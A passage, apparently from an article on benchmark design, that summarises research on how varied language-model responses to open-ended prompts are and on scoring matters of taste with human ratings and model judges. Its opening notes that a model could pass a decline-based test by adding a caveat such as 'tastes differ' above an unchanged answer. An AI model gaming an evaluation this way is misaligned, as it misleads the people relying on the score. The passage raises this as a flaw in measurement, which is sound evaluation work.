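This approach can use the questions a filter rejects as test questions, including ambiguous ones and ones with false premises. It works less well for questions that ask for opinions. Someone who asks for the ten best restaurants in Tokyo wants a list, so a refusal would be unhelpful. Caveats also count as declining, so a model might pass by adding "tastes differ" above the list it would have given anyway.

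### Measuring variety instead of truth

Open-ended prompts can show how varied a model's responses are. To study this, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Hivemind*, kept the kind of prompts that factuality benchmarks remove. They started with 37,426 short English prompts from real conversations and had GPT-4o decide, among other things, whether each allowed one valid response or several. They kept 26,070 open-ended prompts and set apart 8,817 closed ones. Some of the open-ended prompts in the resulting dataset, Infinity-Chat, can still be scored, since 23.6% of them ask for a concept to be explained.

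To measure variety, Jiang and colleagues had each model respond 50 times to each of 100 prompts. They turned every response into a list of numbers and calculated how similar the lists were, with 1 as the maximum. The average similarity between a model's own responses exceeded 0.8 in 79% of cases. Responses from different models were also alike, with averages from 0.71 to 0.82. Two Qwen models produced an identical motto for a self-help page.

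Whether a similarity of 0.8 is high depends on the comparison. Jiang and colleagues mention that responses to unrelated prompts have a similarity of 0.1 to 0.2, though they say this isn't a matched baseline. *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues, 2026) uses a stricter baseline of paired responses that answer the same prompt with different ideas, such as one comparing time to a river and another comparing it to a thief. These pairs typically had a similarity of 0.70 to 0.72, and between 20% and 32% of them exceeded 0.8, compared with 61% of all same-prompt pairs in one of the original tests. So the models do repeat themselves, but less than the comparison with unrelated prompts suggests.

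Counting ideas is easier to interpret than similarity. Schaeffer and colleagues had a language model label what each response compared time to, then calculated the effective number of ideas:

$$N_{\text{eff}} = \exp\left(-\sum_i p_i \ln p_i\right)$$

Here $p_i$ is the share of labels that go to idea $i$. Four equally common ideas give an effective number of 4, and the number falls as one idea becomes dominant. Among 617 responses that offered a single metaphor, 85% compared time to a river, and the effective number was 1.86. But time was one of the least varied of the 12 topics tested, and people have long compared it to a river. Nobody has measured how varied people's responses to the same prompts are. Schaeffer and colleagues ran a small pilot, but suspected that language models had written most of the submissions.

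Variety scores work with almost any divergent prompt, including requests for stories. But they don't measure factuality, since a model that invented ten new restaurants every time would score very well.

### Matters of taste

A benchmark builder can score an open-ended question, such as which city is the best to live in, by asking people which response they prefer. Jiang and colleagues collected 25 ratings, from 1 to 5, for each of 750 responses to open-ended prompts, and 25 votes on each of 500 pairs of responses. People often disagreed, which an average rating doesn't show. If 12 people rate a response 5 and 13 rate it 1, the average is 2.92, almost the same as if all 25 had rated it 3.

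Language models used as judges matched the average human rating less well when responses were similar in quality or when people disagreed about them. Some of this drop would happen with any judge, because small random differences determine the order of responses with nearly the same average rating, and an average of 25 ratings is less precise when the ratings are far apart. The drop is therefore weak evidence that the judges themselves get worse, but it does mean their scores are least informative on questions of taste.

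More raters would make the averages more precise but wouldn't turn them into reference answers. Suppose 15 of 25 people prefer one list of Tokyo restaurants to another. The sampling error is about 10 percentage points, so most of the next 25 might well prefer the other list. With 10,000 raters, a benchmark builder could be confident about which list is more popular among people like the raters, but a model that recommended the less popular one still wouldn't have said anything false.
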